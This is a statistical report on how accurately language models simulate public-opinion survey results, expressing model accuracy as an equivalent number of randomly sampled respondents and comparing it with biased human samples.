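The rise in the ratio with sample size gives some information about how the models' errors vary. The following calculation is approximate and is not from Ivetta and colleagues' paper. It assumes that people's answers to a question have a standard deviation of σ, and that the average answer of n randomly chosen people has a normally distributed error with standard deviation σ/√n.

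If the models had a bias of the same size, b, on every question, the people would come closer whenever their own error was smaller than b. The ratio would be

human-closer ratio = 2Φ(b√n/σ) − 1

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below z. The result for one person implies a bias of about 0.64σ. With that bias, 16 people should come closer 99% of the time, which is well above the observed figure.

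Now suppose that the biases vary from question to question, following a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of τ. Divide the people's error by σ/√n to get u, and the model's bias by τ to get v. Both are standard normal variables, and the people come closer when |u/v| is less than τ√n/σ. If we plot v and u as the coordinates of a point, its direction from the origin is equally likely to be any angle. The angle between that direction and the v-axis is therefore uniform between 0 and π/2, and its tangent is |u/v|. Hence

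human-closer ratio = (2/π) · arctan(τ√n/σ)

The result for one person now implies that τ is about 0.92σ. The table shows what each version predicts for larger samples.

| People | Observed | Same bias on every question | Biases that vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.5% | 47.5% (fitted) | 47.5% (fitted) |
| 2 | 60.8% | 63% | 58% |
| 16 | over 86% | 99% | 83% |
| 128 | 97.6% | over 99.9% | 94% |

With two people, the two versions' predictions are about equally far from the observed ratio. With 16, the version with varying biases is much closer. With 128, the models would win less than once in a trillion cases if the bias were a constant 0.64σ, but they won 2.4% of the time. The varying version predicts 6%, which is too high. The real biases probably vary, with fewer close to zero than a normal distribution implies. If all 90 comparisons count equally, two in which the model was almost exactly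 right would be enough to produce the 2.4%.

When errors are this uneven, a model's average accuracy is a poor guide to its accuracy on a particular question. In the varying version, about 9% of the biases are smaller than 0.1σ and about 10% are larger than 1.5σ. This fits the finding in *Machine Bias* that a model's bias changes randomly from topic to topic. But the curve combines six models, so some of the variation may be between models rather than between questions.

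### Coarse answer scales

The calculation treats answers as continuous, although each respondent can choose only one of the listed options. This matters most for the questions about hardship, where answers are concentrated at one end. In the American data, 91% of people had never gone without safe shelter in the past year (World Values Survey, 2024), and in the Chinese data, 91% had never gone without enough food (World Values Survey, 2023).

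On the shelter question, "never" counts as 4 and the American average is 3.87, so almost every respondent is 0.13 from the average. If a model's average were 3.57, or 0.3 too low, one random person would come closer 91% of the time, compared with about 49% under the normal approximation. If the model's average were 3.80, or 0.07 too low, no single respondent could come closer.

A model that answered "never" for every persona would average 4.00. It would tie with 91% of respondents and beat the rest, so its result would depend more on how the researcher counts ties than on the information in the model. Real silicon samples can behave this way because models often give every persona the most likely answer.

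The approximation works better when the answers are spread out. In the World Values Survey (2024), Americans used the whole ten-point scale on whether incomes should be more equal, with an average of 4.93 and a standard deviation of 2.84. If a model's estimate were one point too high, a single person's answer would be closer to the average 26% of the time, and the approximation gives 28%.

The average has no clear meaning for the question with three options. People said whether their standard of living was better than their parents' (coded 1), worse (2) or about the same (3). The average in the World Values Survey (2024) data for the United States is 1.85. A model that predicted "worse" for every American would have an average of 2.00. That is closer to 1.85 than if it had predicted "better" (1.00) or "about the same" (3.00) for everyone, even though only 21% of respondents said they were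 worse off.

A random-guessing baseline would help show how much of the models' accuracy came from chance. Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026) included one when they tested two open models on American data from the same survey. On the income question, random guesses average 5.5, which is closer to the human average than 83% of Americans' answers. On the shelter question, they average 2.5, and 97% of Americans' answers are closer to the human average. A ratio near 50% for one person can therefore combine questions where guessing does very well with others where it does very badly.

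### Frequent wins and large misses

The human-closer ratio records which source is closer, but not by how much. Suppose we compare two models with random samples of 16 people, whose averages have a standard error of 0.25σ. Model A has a bias of 0.5σ on every question. Model B is exactly right on half the questions and has a bias of 1σ on the rest.

| | Human-closer ratio | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
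| Model A | 95% | 0.50σ |
| Model B | 50% | 0.71σ |
| 16 random people | | 0.25σ |

B's typical error is larger than A's and almost three times that of the human sample, even though B appears to match the human sample and A appears very poor when judged by the ratio.

Statisticians call this way of comparing estimates Pitman closeness and disagree about its value. Robert, Hwang and Strawderman (1993), in *Is Pitman Closeness a Reasonable Criterion*, advise using it "very cautiously, if ever". They say one problem is that it may not rank estimates consistently. Suppose three sources have errors of 1, 2 and 3 points on one question, 3, 1 and 2 on another, and 2, 3 and 1 on a third. The first source beats the second on two of the three questions, the second beats the third on two, and the third beats the first on two.

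Yatracos (2011), in *Pitman's Closeness Criterion and Shrinkage Estimates of the Variance and the S.D*, defends the measure as one criterion among several. Rare, extreme errors can dominate the mean squared error, whereas someone who will use an estimate only once may want to know which source is more likely to be closer to the truth. The two criteria can disagree. When estimating a normal population's variance from two observations, dividing the sum of squares by three gives a lower mean squared error than dividing it by two, but the resulting estimate is farther from the truth 88% of the time.

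Yatracos quotes the statistician C. R. Rao, who would use the ratio unless the user has a definite measure of loss. A charity deciding how much emergency food to buy has such a measure, because a large error is worse for it than a small one. It should care more about mean squared error than the ratio. Bang and colleagues use mean squared error to convert a model's accuracy into a number of respondents.

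### Where the human samples came from

The biggest problem with the conclusion is that the samples of 1 to 128 people contained no selection bias. Ivetta and colleagues drew them at random from the same survey that served as the benchmark, so the sample averages differed from the survey's only by chance. The test therefore compares machine bias with sampling error, although they describe the samples as "potentially biased".

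The subgroup test introduces a demographic skew, since the average answer among upper-class people, for example, may differ from that of the whole population. But the World Values Survey still recruited the members of each subgroup. Someone who interviews friends gets a group that differs from the country in many other ways, such as political interest, occupation and how well its members get on with the interviewer. The working-class women in the survey may therefore be a poor guide to the working-class women a student happens to know.

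Small subgroups also say little about the effect of skew, because chance accounts for most of their error. The formula for varying biases can be extended to show this. If a group's true average differs from the population's by an amount that varies normally across questions, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of d, the ratio becomes

human-closer ratio = (2/π) · arctan(τ / √(d² + σ²/n))

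With τ at 0.92σ, three people should come closer than the model 64% of the time if there is no skew, and 61% if d is 0.3σ. With 42 people, the same skew lowers the rate from 89% to 78%. Three people from an unusual group can therefore outperform these models more than half the time, but mainly because the models are so inaccurate that almost any three people could. The result does not show that the group's skew is harmless.

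The benchmark also has selection bias. In the United States, the cumulative response rate was 15.7%, according to the World Values Survey (2017) fieldwork report. Even after weighting, households with incomes of at least $125,000 made up 11.9% of the sample, compared with 22.2% in a large government survey. In Great Britain, where the pandemic delayed and disrupted the fieldwork, Field reports a 32% response rate in *Religious and other values (4256)*. In Argentina, interviewers who failed to get an interview tried the next household, according to the World Values Survey description of the sample.

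Small samples drawn from this benchmark share its bias, which gives them an advantage over the models. The income gap is a concern because so many of the 15 questions are about money, but its effect is probably small. If people in those richer households scored one point higher than everyone else on a ten-point question, underrepresenting them by 10.3 percentage points would lower the average by about 0.1 points. For the income question, that is about 0.04σ, far less than the typical model bias that the curve implies.

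### Other sources of the models' error

Some of the models' error may come from the mix of personas. The researchers created prompts for each demographic combination, but the paper doesn't explain how they weighted the answers. If rare combinations counted as much as common ones, even a perfect model would give a distorted average. Suppose upper-class people average 7 on a question and everyone else averages 5. If the upper class is 2% of the population but 20% of the personas, the simulated average will be 5.4 instead of 5.04. Weighting the answers by each group's share of the population could correct this error.

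The prompts also gave no date. Americans answered the survey in 2017 and people in Great Britain in 2022, so a model that correctly described living standards in 2025 could still differ from both sets of answers. But the survey data were public, so the models may have been trained on some of the results. If so, being less accurate than a sample of two random people is even stronger evidence against them.

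Combining four countries can also hide errors. In the World Values Survey (2023), 88% of people in China considered themselves better off than their parents, compared with 47% in the United States. A model that estimated 67.5% for both would be correct for the two countries combined, if they counted equally, but wrong by 20.5 points in each. Ivetta and colleagues acknowledge that their combined figures mask local differences. A 2024 study by Qu and Wang, from which they adapted their prompts, found ChatGPT more accurate for Western, English-speaking and developed countries, so the combined figures may be a poor guide to any one of the four.

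The results also come from a single generation of models. The researchers argue that later models won't necessarily represent people better, because the training that makes models behave acceptably may push their answers towards a narrow set of values. That is plausible, but testing it would require comparing older and newer models on the same questions, which this experiment didn't do.

### A test with realistic recruitment

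None of these problems makes it likely that the six models were accurate. The experiment is good evidence that even 16 people drawn at random would usually have given a more accurate average than these models with these prompts. Someone who can reach only friends or students needs a different test, in which the human samples have the faults of real convenience samples.

One inexpensive version would use the three opt-in samples that Mercer and Lau compared with government benchmarks. A researcher could repeatedly draw 16 or 50 people from each sample, ask several models the same questions, and measure the errors of both against the government figures. The human samples would contain real selection bias, including the bogus answers that opt-in surveys attract.

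Testing personal circles would require new interviews. A researcher could ask 50 people of different ages, occupations and regions to interview 16 acquaintances each, while a high-quality survey put the same questions to a random sample of the whole population. Each set of 16 would need its own score, because pooling all 800 interviews would let one interviewer's left-leaning friends offset another's right-leaning ones, removing much of the bias the test is meant to measure.

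The models could not have seen newly collected answers, but some of those answers might be written by AI. Ivetta and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zhang in which around 34% of people used AI tools to help answer survey questions. The older World Values Survey data mostly avoid this problem, because nearly all of the interviews took place before chatbots were widely available.

If new interviews are too expensive, a researcher can add selection bias to random draws from a benchmark. For example, the researcher can make each person's chance of entering the sample proportional to e^(λy/σ), where y is the person's answer, σ is the standard deviation of the answers, and λ sets the strength of the bias. With λ at 0.2, someone whose answer is one standard deviation above the average is 1.22 times as likely to take part as someone with an average answer. If answers are normally distributed, this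 method shifts the expected sample average by λσ. The researcher can repeat the comparison with different values of λ and use the errors of actual opt-in samples to judge which values are realistic.

In any of these versions, the researcher should weight the personas by census shares, fix several prompts in advance, and report each model and country separately. The researcher should also report the mean squared error and a random guesser's score alongside the human-closer ratio. For questions with only a few options, it is better to estimate the share of people choosing each option than the average of the answers' numeric codes.

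## Expressing a model's accuracy as a number of respondents

Bang and colleagues define a model's worth in respondents as the number of randomly drawn people whose average squared error would equal the model's. Unlike the human-closer ratio, this measure reflects the size of the model's errors.

### The definition of worth

Suppose a share θₖ of the population would choose option k. Record one person's answer as 1 for the option they choose and 0 for the others. Its variance, added up over the options, is

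V = Σ θₖ(1 − θₖ)

The shares in a random sample of n people then have an expected squared error of V/n. Let G be the model's mean squared error, added up over the options in the same way. The model is worth r respondents if V/r = G, so

r = V/G

If 60% of people would say yes and 40% no, V is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48. A random sample of 100 people then has an expected squared error of 0.0048. Each option contributes half of this, so the typical error per option is 4.9 percentage points. A model as accurate as a random sample of 23 people has a typical error of about 10 points. Halving that error would make the model as accurate as a sample four times as large.

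One question is not enough to judge a model. A guess that gives every option an equal share is only 10 points off when opinion splits 60–40, which makes it worth 24 respondents. When opinion splits 80–20, the same guess is 30 points off and worth fewer than two. Bang and colleagues therefore average V and G over many questions before dividing the average V by the average G. If they calculated the number of respondents for each question and averaged those numbers instead, a few questions that the model got nearly right by luck would dominate the result. For example, a model that misses one 60–40 question by 2 points and another by 14 is worth 600 respondents on the first and 12 on the second, an average of 306. Dividing the average V by the average G gives 24.

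The same number of respondents can correspond to different errors in percentage points. A random sample of 23 people has a typical error of 4.5 points when 95% of the population chooses one of two options, compared with about 10 points when the population is evenly split. The number also refers to a simple random sample. If a poll's weights increase its variance by half, a model as accurate as 23 randomly sampled people is as accurate as about 35 of that poll's respondents.

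### What sixteen models were worth

Bang and colleagues tested sixteen models from six developers, mostly by asking for direct estimates, and did not let them search the web. They used 961 older questions from seven survey programmes, counting a question asked in two countries twice. Another 250 questions came from polls that nine pollsters ran in nine countries between 1 October and 6 November 2026, after the developers had trained the models.

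The models' estimates were as accurate as those from a sample of 6 to 23 respondents on the older questions and 7 to 49 on the new ones. Claude Fable 5.2 was the most accurate on both sets. The table gives the equivalent number of respondents for three models and for a guess of equal shares for all options.

| Source of questions | Questions | Equal shares | Qwen3.8-27B | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 |
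|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Social Survey (US) | 21 | 7 | 19 | 56 | 345 |
| OpinionQA (Pew surveys of Americans) | 160 | 3 | 12 | 38 | 79 |
| European Social Survey | 160 | 7 | 11 | 36 | 45 |
| International Social Survey Programme | 160 | 5 | 9 | 25 | 27 |
| Afrobarometer | 160 | 4 | 5 | 16 | 17 |
| Latinobarómetro | 160 | 6 | 7 | 17 | 17 |
| GlobalOpinionQA (many countries) | 140 | 4 | 5 | 12 | 13 |
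| New polls, US | 149 | 5 | 11 | 44 | 54 |
| New polls, other countries | 101 | 7 | 10 | 27 | 44 |

Across all the older questions, assuming equal shares for each answer option was as accurate as surveying 4 respondents. The average real answer to other questions with the same options was as accurate as 8 respondents, and another population's answer to the same question was as accurate as 10. The five open models, which anyone can download, were as accurate as 6 to 8. A researcher who finds the same question in a foreign survey may therefore get a better estimate by copying its result than by asking one of these models.

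Even the best model was only as accurate as a sample of 13 to 17 respondents on Afrobarometer, Latinobarómetro and GlobalOpinionQA, which cover many populations with little presence online. A researcher studying one of these populations should not rely on the overall figure of 23.

Accuracy also varied from question to question. On three-quarters of the older questions, Claude Fable 5.2's error was smaller than the typical error of a random sample of 23 people, but the worst tenth of questions contributed 51% of its total squared error. A random sample's errors are also uneven. If they follow a normal distribution with the same spread on every yes/no question, the worst tenth contributes about 44%, and less when questions have more options. However, a model tends to miss the same questions every time, while a random sample's worst questions change from one sample to the next and more interviews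 reduce its errors on all questions.

A researcher with a new survey has to estimate a model's worth in respondents from other questions. When Bang and colleagues did this for each model and each set of surveys, the estimate was typically 0.84 times the true value, but it ranged from 0.07 to 2.03 times. The estimate is therefore only a rough guide for planning unless the earlier questions closely resemble the new ones.

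Small groups are harder to estimate. On 246 questions from weekly American polls, the eleven GPT and Claude models were as accurate as polling 6 to 27 members of a group, on average over twenty demographic and political groups. A baseline that assumed every group answered exactly like the poll's whole population was as accurate as polling 15 members. For broad groups such as men and women, whose views are close to the average, the baseline was as accurate as polling 179 members, compared with 34 for the best model.

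### Questions the models may have seen

Claude Fable 5.2 scored 345 on the General Social Survey, far above its scores of 13 to 79 on the other six programmes, though 21 questions are too few to give a precise figure. The high score may be a sign that the model memorized some of the survey's results during training, since they are public and widely cited.

The polls held after training are a better test for memorization. The models ranked in almost the same order on them as on the older questions, with a correlation of 0.98, so memorization does not explain why some models did better than others. Most models were worth more respondents on the new polls, but this doesn't show that memorization had no effect, because the new polls came mainly from the United States and Western Europe, where every model does better. On American questions alone, Claude Fable 5.2 fell from 79 respondents on OpinionQA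 to 54 on the new polls, while GPT-6 Astra rose from 38 to 44. The questions also differ, so neither change measures memorization directly.

Asking a model whether it remembers survey results doesn't establish whether its estimates draw on them. In *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels*, Doudkin (2026) found that models declined to recite published tables, but notes that they could still have started from remembered figures and adjusted them. He also tested three narrow demographic groups with unpublished results. For these groups, neither simulated people nor direct estimates were more accurate than the national figures.

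New polls can also repeat old questions. In the weekly polls, Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 75 respondents on questions that appeared in more than one report and 28 on questions that appeared only once. Presidential approval, for example, changes slowly, so a model trained on last spring's figure can come close to this autumn's. Such questions did little to raise the scores on the 250 new poll questions. Without them, Claude Fable 5.2's worth fell only from 49 to 48 respondents.

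### Why averaging models barely helps

Averaging two estimates helps only if their errors differ. Suppose two models have the same mean squared error, G, and their errors, e₁ and e₂, have a correlation of ρ. The squared error of their average is

(e₁ + e₂)²/4 = (e₁² + 2e₁e₂ + e₂²)/4

Averaging the estimates of two equally accurate models gives an expected squared error of G(1 + ρ)/2, where G is the expected squared error of each model alone and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Averaging therefore multiplies the number of respondents a model is worth by 2/(1 + ρ). That number doubles if the errors are uncorrelated, but rises by only 11% if the correlation is 0.8. For m equally accurate models, the multiplier is m/(1 + (m − 1)ρ), which never exceeds 1/ρ. At a correlation of 0.8, any number of models worth 20 respondents each would be worth less than 25 together.

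Bang and colleagues calculate that the sixteen models together would have been worth 207 respondents on the older questions if the models' errors had been unrelated. The combination was actually worth 25, compared with 23 for the best model alone. Even this small gain is overstated, because the researchers weighted the models in the way that worked best on those same questions. On the new polls, the combination was worth 50 and the best model 49. The researchers then held their methods fixed and tested eleven models on two later weekly polls, where the combination was worth 34 and the best model 33.

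Adding a model from a different company helped only slightly. The errors of GPT and Claude models of similar strength had correlations of 0.68 to 0.81, and combining such a pair gave a gain of 5% to 15%. Across all 120 pairs of models, the median gain over the better model in the pair was 2.7%, about the same as from asking one model twice.

Adding a weaker model to an average can fail to improve the estimate. Suppose one model understates support for a policy by six points, and another makes the same error plus some random error. Giving the second model any weight adds its random error without reducing the six-point error. The models' actual errors were close to this pattern. On a different measure of error, Kullback–Leibler divergence, the unweighted average of all sixteen models was 20% worse than the best model alone.

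Bang and colleagues suggest that the models learned from much the same public record and therefore lack the same information. They didn't test this explanation, and they note that models with web access or special training on surveys might make different errors.

Models sometimes err in opposite directions. When Huang and Lee had models predict people's views on vaccine safety, GPT-5.4-mini's average was 0.67 points too far towards agreement on a five-point scale, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's was 0.56 points too far towards disagreement. Averaging the two would have left an error of only about 0.06. But on confidence in the government's oversight of vaccine safety, 43% of people chose the most confident answer, while three models predicted 5%, 14% and 28%, so no average of the three could reach 43%. Without human answers, a researcher could not have known that averaging would help on the first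 question but not on the second.

### When agreement hides an error

Shared errors also make agreement between models weak evidence that they are right. The two strongest models that Bang and colleagues tested gave estimates much closer to each other (a mean squared distance of 0.011) than to the real shares (about 0.03 for each model). When the best model missed by more than five points, the second-best erred in the same direction 93% of the time.

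In *Wrong Together*, Zerhoudi (2026) tested whether disagreement between models can help researchers detect bad estimates. Six models answered 60 questions from GlobalOpinionQA as randomly chosen people from each of 12 countries. Zerhoudi counted an estimate as invalid if it was more than ten points off, after allowing for chance error, and left out cases where the data were inconclusive. He then calculated how often the models disagreed more on an invalid estimate than on a valid one, where 50% would mean disagreement was useless. The result was 71% for estimates of a country's share and 87% for estimates of the difference between two countries.

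Disagreement among the models can't reveal an error they all share, because adding the same amount to every estimate leaves the distances between them unchanged. Zerhoudi found that 58% of the variance in the models' errors was common to all six, and that 65% of this common part was the same in every country. An error that is the same in two countries cancels when one estimate is subtracted from the other, so disagreement is a better guide to error in the difference between countries than in the estimate for a single country.

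Zerhoudi confirmed this by estimating the common error for each question from seven countries and subtracting it from the estimates for the other five. The average error fell from 19.4 points to 12.9, but the disagreement between models didn't change. The correction required real answers to the same questions from other countries, which a researcher with a new question wouldn't have.

Disagreement can still help a researcher decide what to check first. Of the differences between countries that the data could settle, 63.7% were invalid. Setting aside the fifth of all differences with the most disagreement reduced this share to 54.8%.

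### Choosing how many simulated answers to use

Huang, Wu and Wang (2025, revised June 2026) use a different method to express accuracy as a number of people in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* They look for the number of simulated answers that gives a confidence interval wide enough to allow for the model's bias. The interval narrows as answers are added, so too many make it miss the human average and too few leave it too wide to be useful.

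The researcher needs a set of similar questions with known human results. For each question, they generate many simulated answers and calculate an interval from the first answer, the first two, and so on. They then choose the largest number, k, for which the intervals rarely miss the human average at k and at every smaller number.

For 95% intervals, the limit on misses is 2.5% rather than 5%, because the intervals are checked against averages from human samples rather than the true values. When an interval lies entirely above the true value, the sample average has about an even chance of being below the true value, and then the interval misses both. If the sample average is above the true value, it may fall inside the interval, and the miss isn't counted. The observed miss rate can therefore be as low as half the true rate.

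Because bias makes ordinary intervals miss the true value too often at any sample size, Huang and colleagues widen them by a factor of √C and divide the chosen k by C. They compare the model to the Mechanical Turk, an eighteenth-century chess machine with a person hidden inside. The model can similarly be pictured as a call centre staffed by a few dozen people drawn at random from the population, one of whom answers each request. However many requests the researcher sends, they can learn only the average view of the people who work there, and k/C estimates how many people that is.

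To see how this number relates to worth, let μ be the human share who say yes and m the model's average over many runs. Define the relative squared error as

Δ = (μ − m)² / (m(1 − m))

When k is large, the widened interval contains μ if Δ is no greater than 1.96² × C/k. For this to hold on 95% of questions, k/C can be at most

1.96² / (95th percentile of Δ)

This number depends on the model's larger errors, whereas r depends on the average squared error. The two would be about equal if the relative errors followed a normal distribution, because the 95th percentile of a squared normal error is 1.96² times its average. Bang and colleagues applied the formula to their sixteen models and found a median ratio to r of 1.02. But the theory guarantees only that the relevant percentile lies between the 90th and the 97.5th. The ratio was 1.93 with the 90th percentile and 0.57 with the 97.5th. The models'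 rankings were similar whichever percentile was used.

The formula also uses the variance of the model's answers instead of people's. If the true share is 5% and the model estimates 1%, the squared error is 0.0016. Dividing the human variance by this error gives about 30 respondents for that question, while dividing the model's variance by it gives about 6. The method of Huang and colleagues therefore penalises a model more for being nearly unanimous when people are not.

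Huang and colleagues estimated that GPT-4o was worth about 58 people on 385 OpinionQA questions. All eight models they tested were worth about 20 people or fewer at simulating whether school students would answer mathematics questions correctly. Bang and colleagues' OpinionQA figure for GPT-6 Astra was 38, lower than the 58 for GPT-4o. This does not show that the older model is more accurate, because Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o answer as personas and scored its average answer on a scale from −1 to 1, which let errors on different options offset each other. They also used much wider intervals than usual.

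The following rough estimate of the effect of those wide intervals is not from the paper. With C set to 2, a result of 58 corresponds to 116 simulated answers. If those answers have a standard deviation of 0.5, the interval formula gives a margin of about ±0.55, compared with the usual ±0.13 for 58 random people with the same standard deviation. If GPT-4o's errors followed a normal distribution and exceeded 0.55 on 2.5% of questions, its typical error would be about 0.25, the same as for four random people. A few unusually large errors could produce the same margin with a smaller typical error, and the model would then be as accurate as a sample of more than four people.

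Other researchers use similar names for different quantities. *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (Gao, Han and Liang, 2026) defines a model's "equivalent sample size" as the amount of training data a chosen algorithm needs to match the model's predictive accuracy. A claim that a model is worth a certain number of people therefore means little without a definition of that number.

### Why the World Values Survey result is so much lower

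The formula for r also applies to the World Values Survey results of Ivetta and colleagues. They scored the average answer, so V is the variance of people's answers, σ², and G is the average squared bias of the models. Under the earlier assumption that the biases vary normally with standard deviation τ, G is τ² and r = σ²/τ². The formula for the human-closer ratio becomes

human-closer ratio = (2/π) · arctan(√(n/r))

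The ratio is 50% when n equals r, so a model's worth is the sample size at which people and models come closer equally often. In this test, that size was between one and two people, so the models were worth just over one respondent. Solving the formula for samples of one, two and sixteen people gives worths of 1.2, 1.0 and 0.8 respondents. A sample of 128 gives only 0.2, because the assumption of a normal distribution fits poorly at that size.

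Bang and colleagues' models were worth 6 to 23 respondents on the older questions, but part of that difference may come from the choice of questions. The closest match is GlobalOpinionQA, which takes its questions from the World Values Survey and Pew's international surveys. On those questions, the sixteen models were worth 5 to 13 respondents, still far more than one.

Newer models may explain some of the remaining gap. On all the older questions, GPT-5.6 Sol was as accurate as 14 respondents, GPT-6 Sol as 16 and GPT-6.1 Sol as 20. Ivetta and colleagues' experiment predates all three models.

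They also used personas, while Bang and colleagues mostly asked for percentages directly. In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) found direct estimates more accurate than simulated answers, as Jang and colleagues did. In Doudkin's tests on questions that allow several answers, direct estimates missed by an average of 6.3 points and personas by 12.4. If their root-mean-square errors were in the same ratio, the direct estimates would be worth about four times as many respondents as the personas. But the personas' error fell to 5.3 points when they gave a probability for each option instead of choosing, so the forced choice, rather than the persona, may have caused the larger error.

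In Bang and colleagues' study, the worth of three small open models depended heavily on the method. When the researchers addressed each model as a member of the population and used its raw probabilities for the answer letters, the models were worth 1.3, 1.8 and 3.9 respondents, less than an estimate that gives every answer an equal share. Adjusting the probabilities with two constants estimated from other surveys raised all three to between 6 and 7. But replacing direct estimates with sixteen personas lowered Claude Fable 5.2's worth only from 23.2 to 22.0. Personas therefore don't always reduce accuracy much, and their effect on the models Ivetta and colleagues used is unknown.

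The choice of error measure could widen or narrow the gap. Suppose people choose each of four ratings equally often, and a model moves 10% of all respondents from a rating of 1 to another rating. The squared error of the shares is the same whichever rating they move to, and by that measure the model is as accurate as a sample of 38 respondents. If they move to a rating of 2, the average rises by 0.1, and the model estimates the average as accurately as a sample of 125. If they move to 4, the average rises by 0.3, and the equivalent sample is 14.

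A model's worth in respondents also depends on which questions are asked. In the American data, random guesses are worth about 25 respondents on the World Values Survey's question about income equality, but only about a tenth of a respondent on its question about going without shelter. A few questions like the one about shelter could lower a model's worth across a set of only 15.

Zerhoudi's experiment falls between the two studies. It used GlobalOpinionQA questions, but its models, which included GPT-4o and other older systems, answered as individual people. The six models' combined estimates missed by an average of 20 percentage points per option. The mean squared error was therefore at least 0.04 per option, while the variance of one person's answer can't exceed 0.25, so the models together were worth at most about six respondents. This result is compatible with an effect of newer models,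 direct estimates or both. Separating the two effects would require testing old and new models with both methods, using the same questions and the same measure of error.

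## When a skewed sample becomes worse than a model

Bang and colleagues give a formula for comparing models with people drawn at random. Someone who can reach only friends, students or online volunteers needs to compare models with a skewed sample instead, and can do so by extending the formula slightly.

### The worth of a biased sample

The squared error of a biased sample has a part due to chance, V/n, and a part due to recruitment. Let B be the squared bias added up over the answer options. Then

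worth of a biased sample = V / (V/n + B)

As n grows, V/n approaches zero and the worth approaches its upper limit, V/B. On a yes/no question where a share p would say yes, a bias of b in that share means a bias of −b in the share saying no. Summing over both answers gives B = 2b² and V = 2p(1 − p), so the limit is p(1 − p)/b².

Suppose 60% of people would say yes, and recruitment shifts the estimate by six points. Then V is 0.48 and B is 2 × 0.06² = 0.0072. A sample of 25 people recruited this way is as accurate as a random sample of 0.48/(0.0192 + 0.0072), or about 18. A sample of 100 is as accurate as a random sample of 40, and a sample of 1,000 as accurate as one of about 63. However many people are recruited, the equivalent random sample never exceeds 67.

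A model worth r respondents beats the sample when r exceeds the sample's worth. Setting the two equal gives the break-even bias:

b² = p(1 − p) × (1/r − 1/n)

The table applies both formulas to a 60–40 question. The calculation is original to this report. The models worth 23 and 49 correspond to the best model's scores on older questions and new polls, respectively.

| People interviewed | Worth with a 3-point bias | Worth with a 6-point bias | Worth with a 10-point bias | Break-even bias against a model worth 23 | Break-even bias against a model worth 49 |
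|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 23 | 18 | 12 | 2.9 points | Model always wins |
| 50 | 42 | 29 | 16 | 7.5 points | 1.0 point |
| 100 | 73 | 40 | 19 | 9.0 points | 5.0 points |
| 1,000 | 211 | 63 | 23 | 10.1 points | 6.8 points |
| No limit | 267 | 67 | 24 | 10.2 points | 7.0 points |

A sample of any size is less accurate than a model that matches a random sample of 23 people once the sample's bias passes about ten points. For a model that matches 49 people, the threshold is about seven points. Small samples fall behind at a much lower bias, because random sampling error already makes them nearly as inaccurate as the model. For populations with little presence online, even the best model only matched a random sample of about 13 to 17 people, so a large sample could have a bias of 12 to 14 points and still be more accurate.

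The break-even bias is smaller when most people would give the same answer. If 90% would say yes, a model as accurate as a random sample of 23 people beats any sample with a bias above 6.3 points. All these figures assume that the model's average equivalent sample size applies to the question at hand.

The formula also requires the average squared bias, which is larger than the square of the average bias. Errors of two and ten points average six, but their root mean square is 7.2. The opt-in samples that Mercer and Lau tested had an average error of 5.8 points. If those errors followed a normal distribution, their root mean square would be about 7.3 points. On 60–40 questions, such samples could then be worth at most about 45 respondents, well above 23 and slightly below 49.

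Some real samples are worth less. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (Chooi, 2026) repeats Meng's analysis on the 2024 edition of the same large online survey, now called the Cooperative Election Study. The survey's organisers pick panel members who resemble a random sample of American adults. Before weighting, the 4,222 respondents in Texas were worth a random sample of 19 people for estimating Donald Trump's vote share, and the 85 in Vermont were worth 12. Every state fell between 12 and 22, a narrow range partly because the calculation uses one average correlation between responding and voting for Trump.

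The same respondents gave a much better estimate of Kamala Harris's share, with a typical error across states of 5 points, compared with 13 for Trump. Near an even split, random samples of about 100 and 15 people would have the same typical errors. A model as accurate as 23 random respondents would therefore have estimated Trump's share better than this sample did, but Harris's share worse. Some of the accuracy on Harris probably came from errors cancelling out, since among people with confirmed votes the error rose to 7 points for Harris and fell to 12 for Trump.

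### What a researcher can find out about each error

A researcher can compare the people in a sample with known facts about the population. Suppose half the country's voters chose party X at the last election, but 65% of the people in the sample did. In the sample, 55% of X's voters favour a lower voting age, compared with 25% of everyone else. The excess of X voters then raises the estimate by

0.15 × (55 − 25) = 4.5 points

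Weighting by past vote removes this error, whether chance or recruitment produced it. With 50 people, the 30-point gap between the two groups has a standard error of about 14 points, but this makes the correction uncertain by only about two points. The check does not show how the X voters who took part differ from those who did not.

Elections allow a more complete check, because the published result shows the whole error in a survey's estimate of the vote. In *Correcting for Differential Nonresponse Using Past Election Data*, Metrick and Wang (2026) measured this error in the 2020 Cooperative Election Study and used it to correct the 2024 survey. They first estimated the vote in each of the 436 congressional districts with multilevel regression and poststratification, adjusting for age, sex, race, education and the district's previous vote. These estimates still put the Republican share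 16 to 18 points too low on average in both years. In an evenly divided district, only 37.5% of the survey's 2020 respondents would have been Republican voters.

Their correction works on the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). It adds 0.752 to offset the missing Republicans, then divides by 0.725 to undo the statistical model's tendency to pull district estimates together. These two steps raise an estimate of 35% to about 55%. With both constants taken from 2020, the typical error in 2024 was 4.1 points, and the 95% intervals contained the result in 98.2% of districts. Near an even split, the uncorrected estimate was less accurate than a random sample of ten people, while the corrected one was about as accurate as a random sample of 150. Chooi tried a simpler correction based on the 2016 survey, which cut the typical error in Trump's state-level share from 13 points to 5.

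These are unusually favourable cases. Trump was a candidate in all three elections, and most districts voted much as they had four years earlier. Even so, the corrected district estimates were 1.6 points too low on average, because the bias had grown. The tendency of corrected estimates to be too Republican in heavily Hispanic districts was less than a quarter as strong in 2024 as in 2020. The direction of the bias can also change. Metrick and Wang cite a study of telephone polls from 1988, in which Republican supporters were slightly more likely to respond than Democratic ones.

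A researcher can also ask a model how people voted, but a correct answer is weak evidence that its other answers are accurate. The result may have been in the training data, and a model's errors can change direction from topic to topic. With either source, researchers have to infer the error on a new question from other questions, but the inference is stronger for a human sample because the same people answer every question. If the sample has too many X voters, the estimate will be off on every question where X voters differ from everyone else, and researchers can measure that difference in the data.

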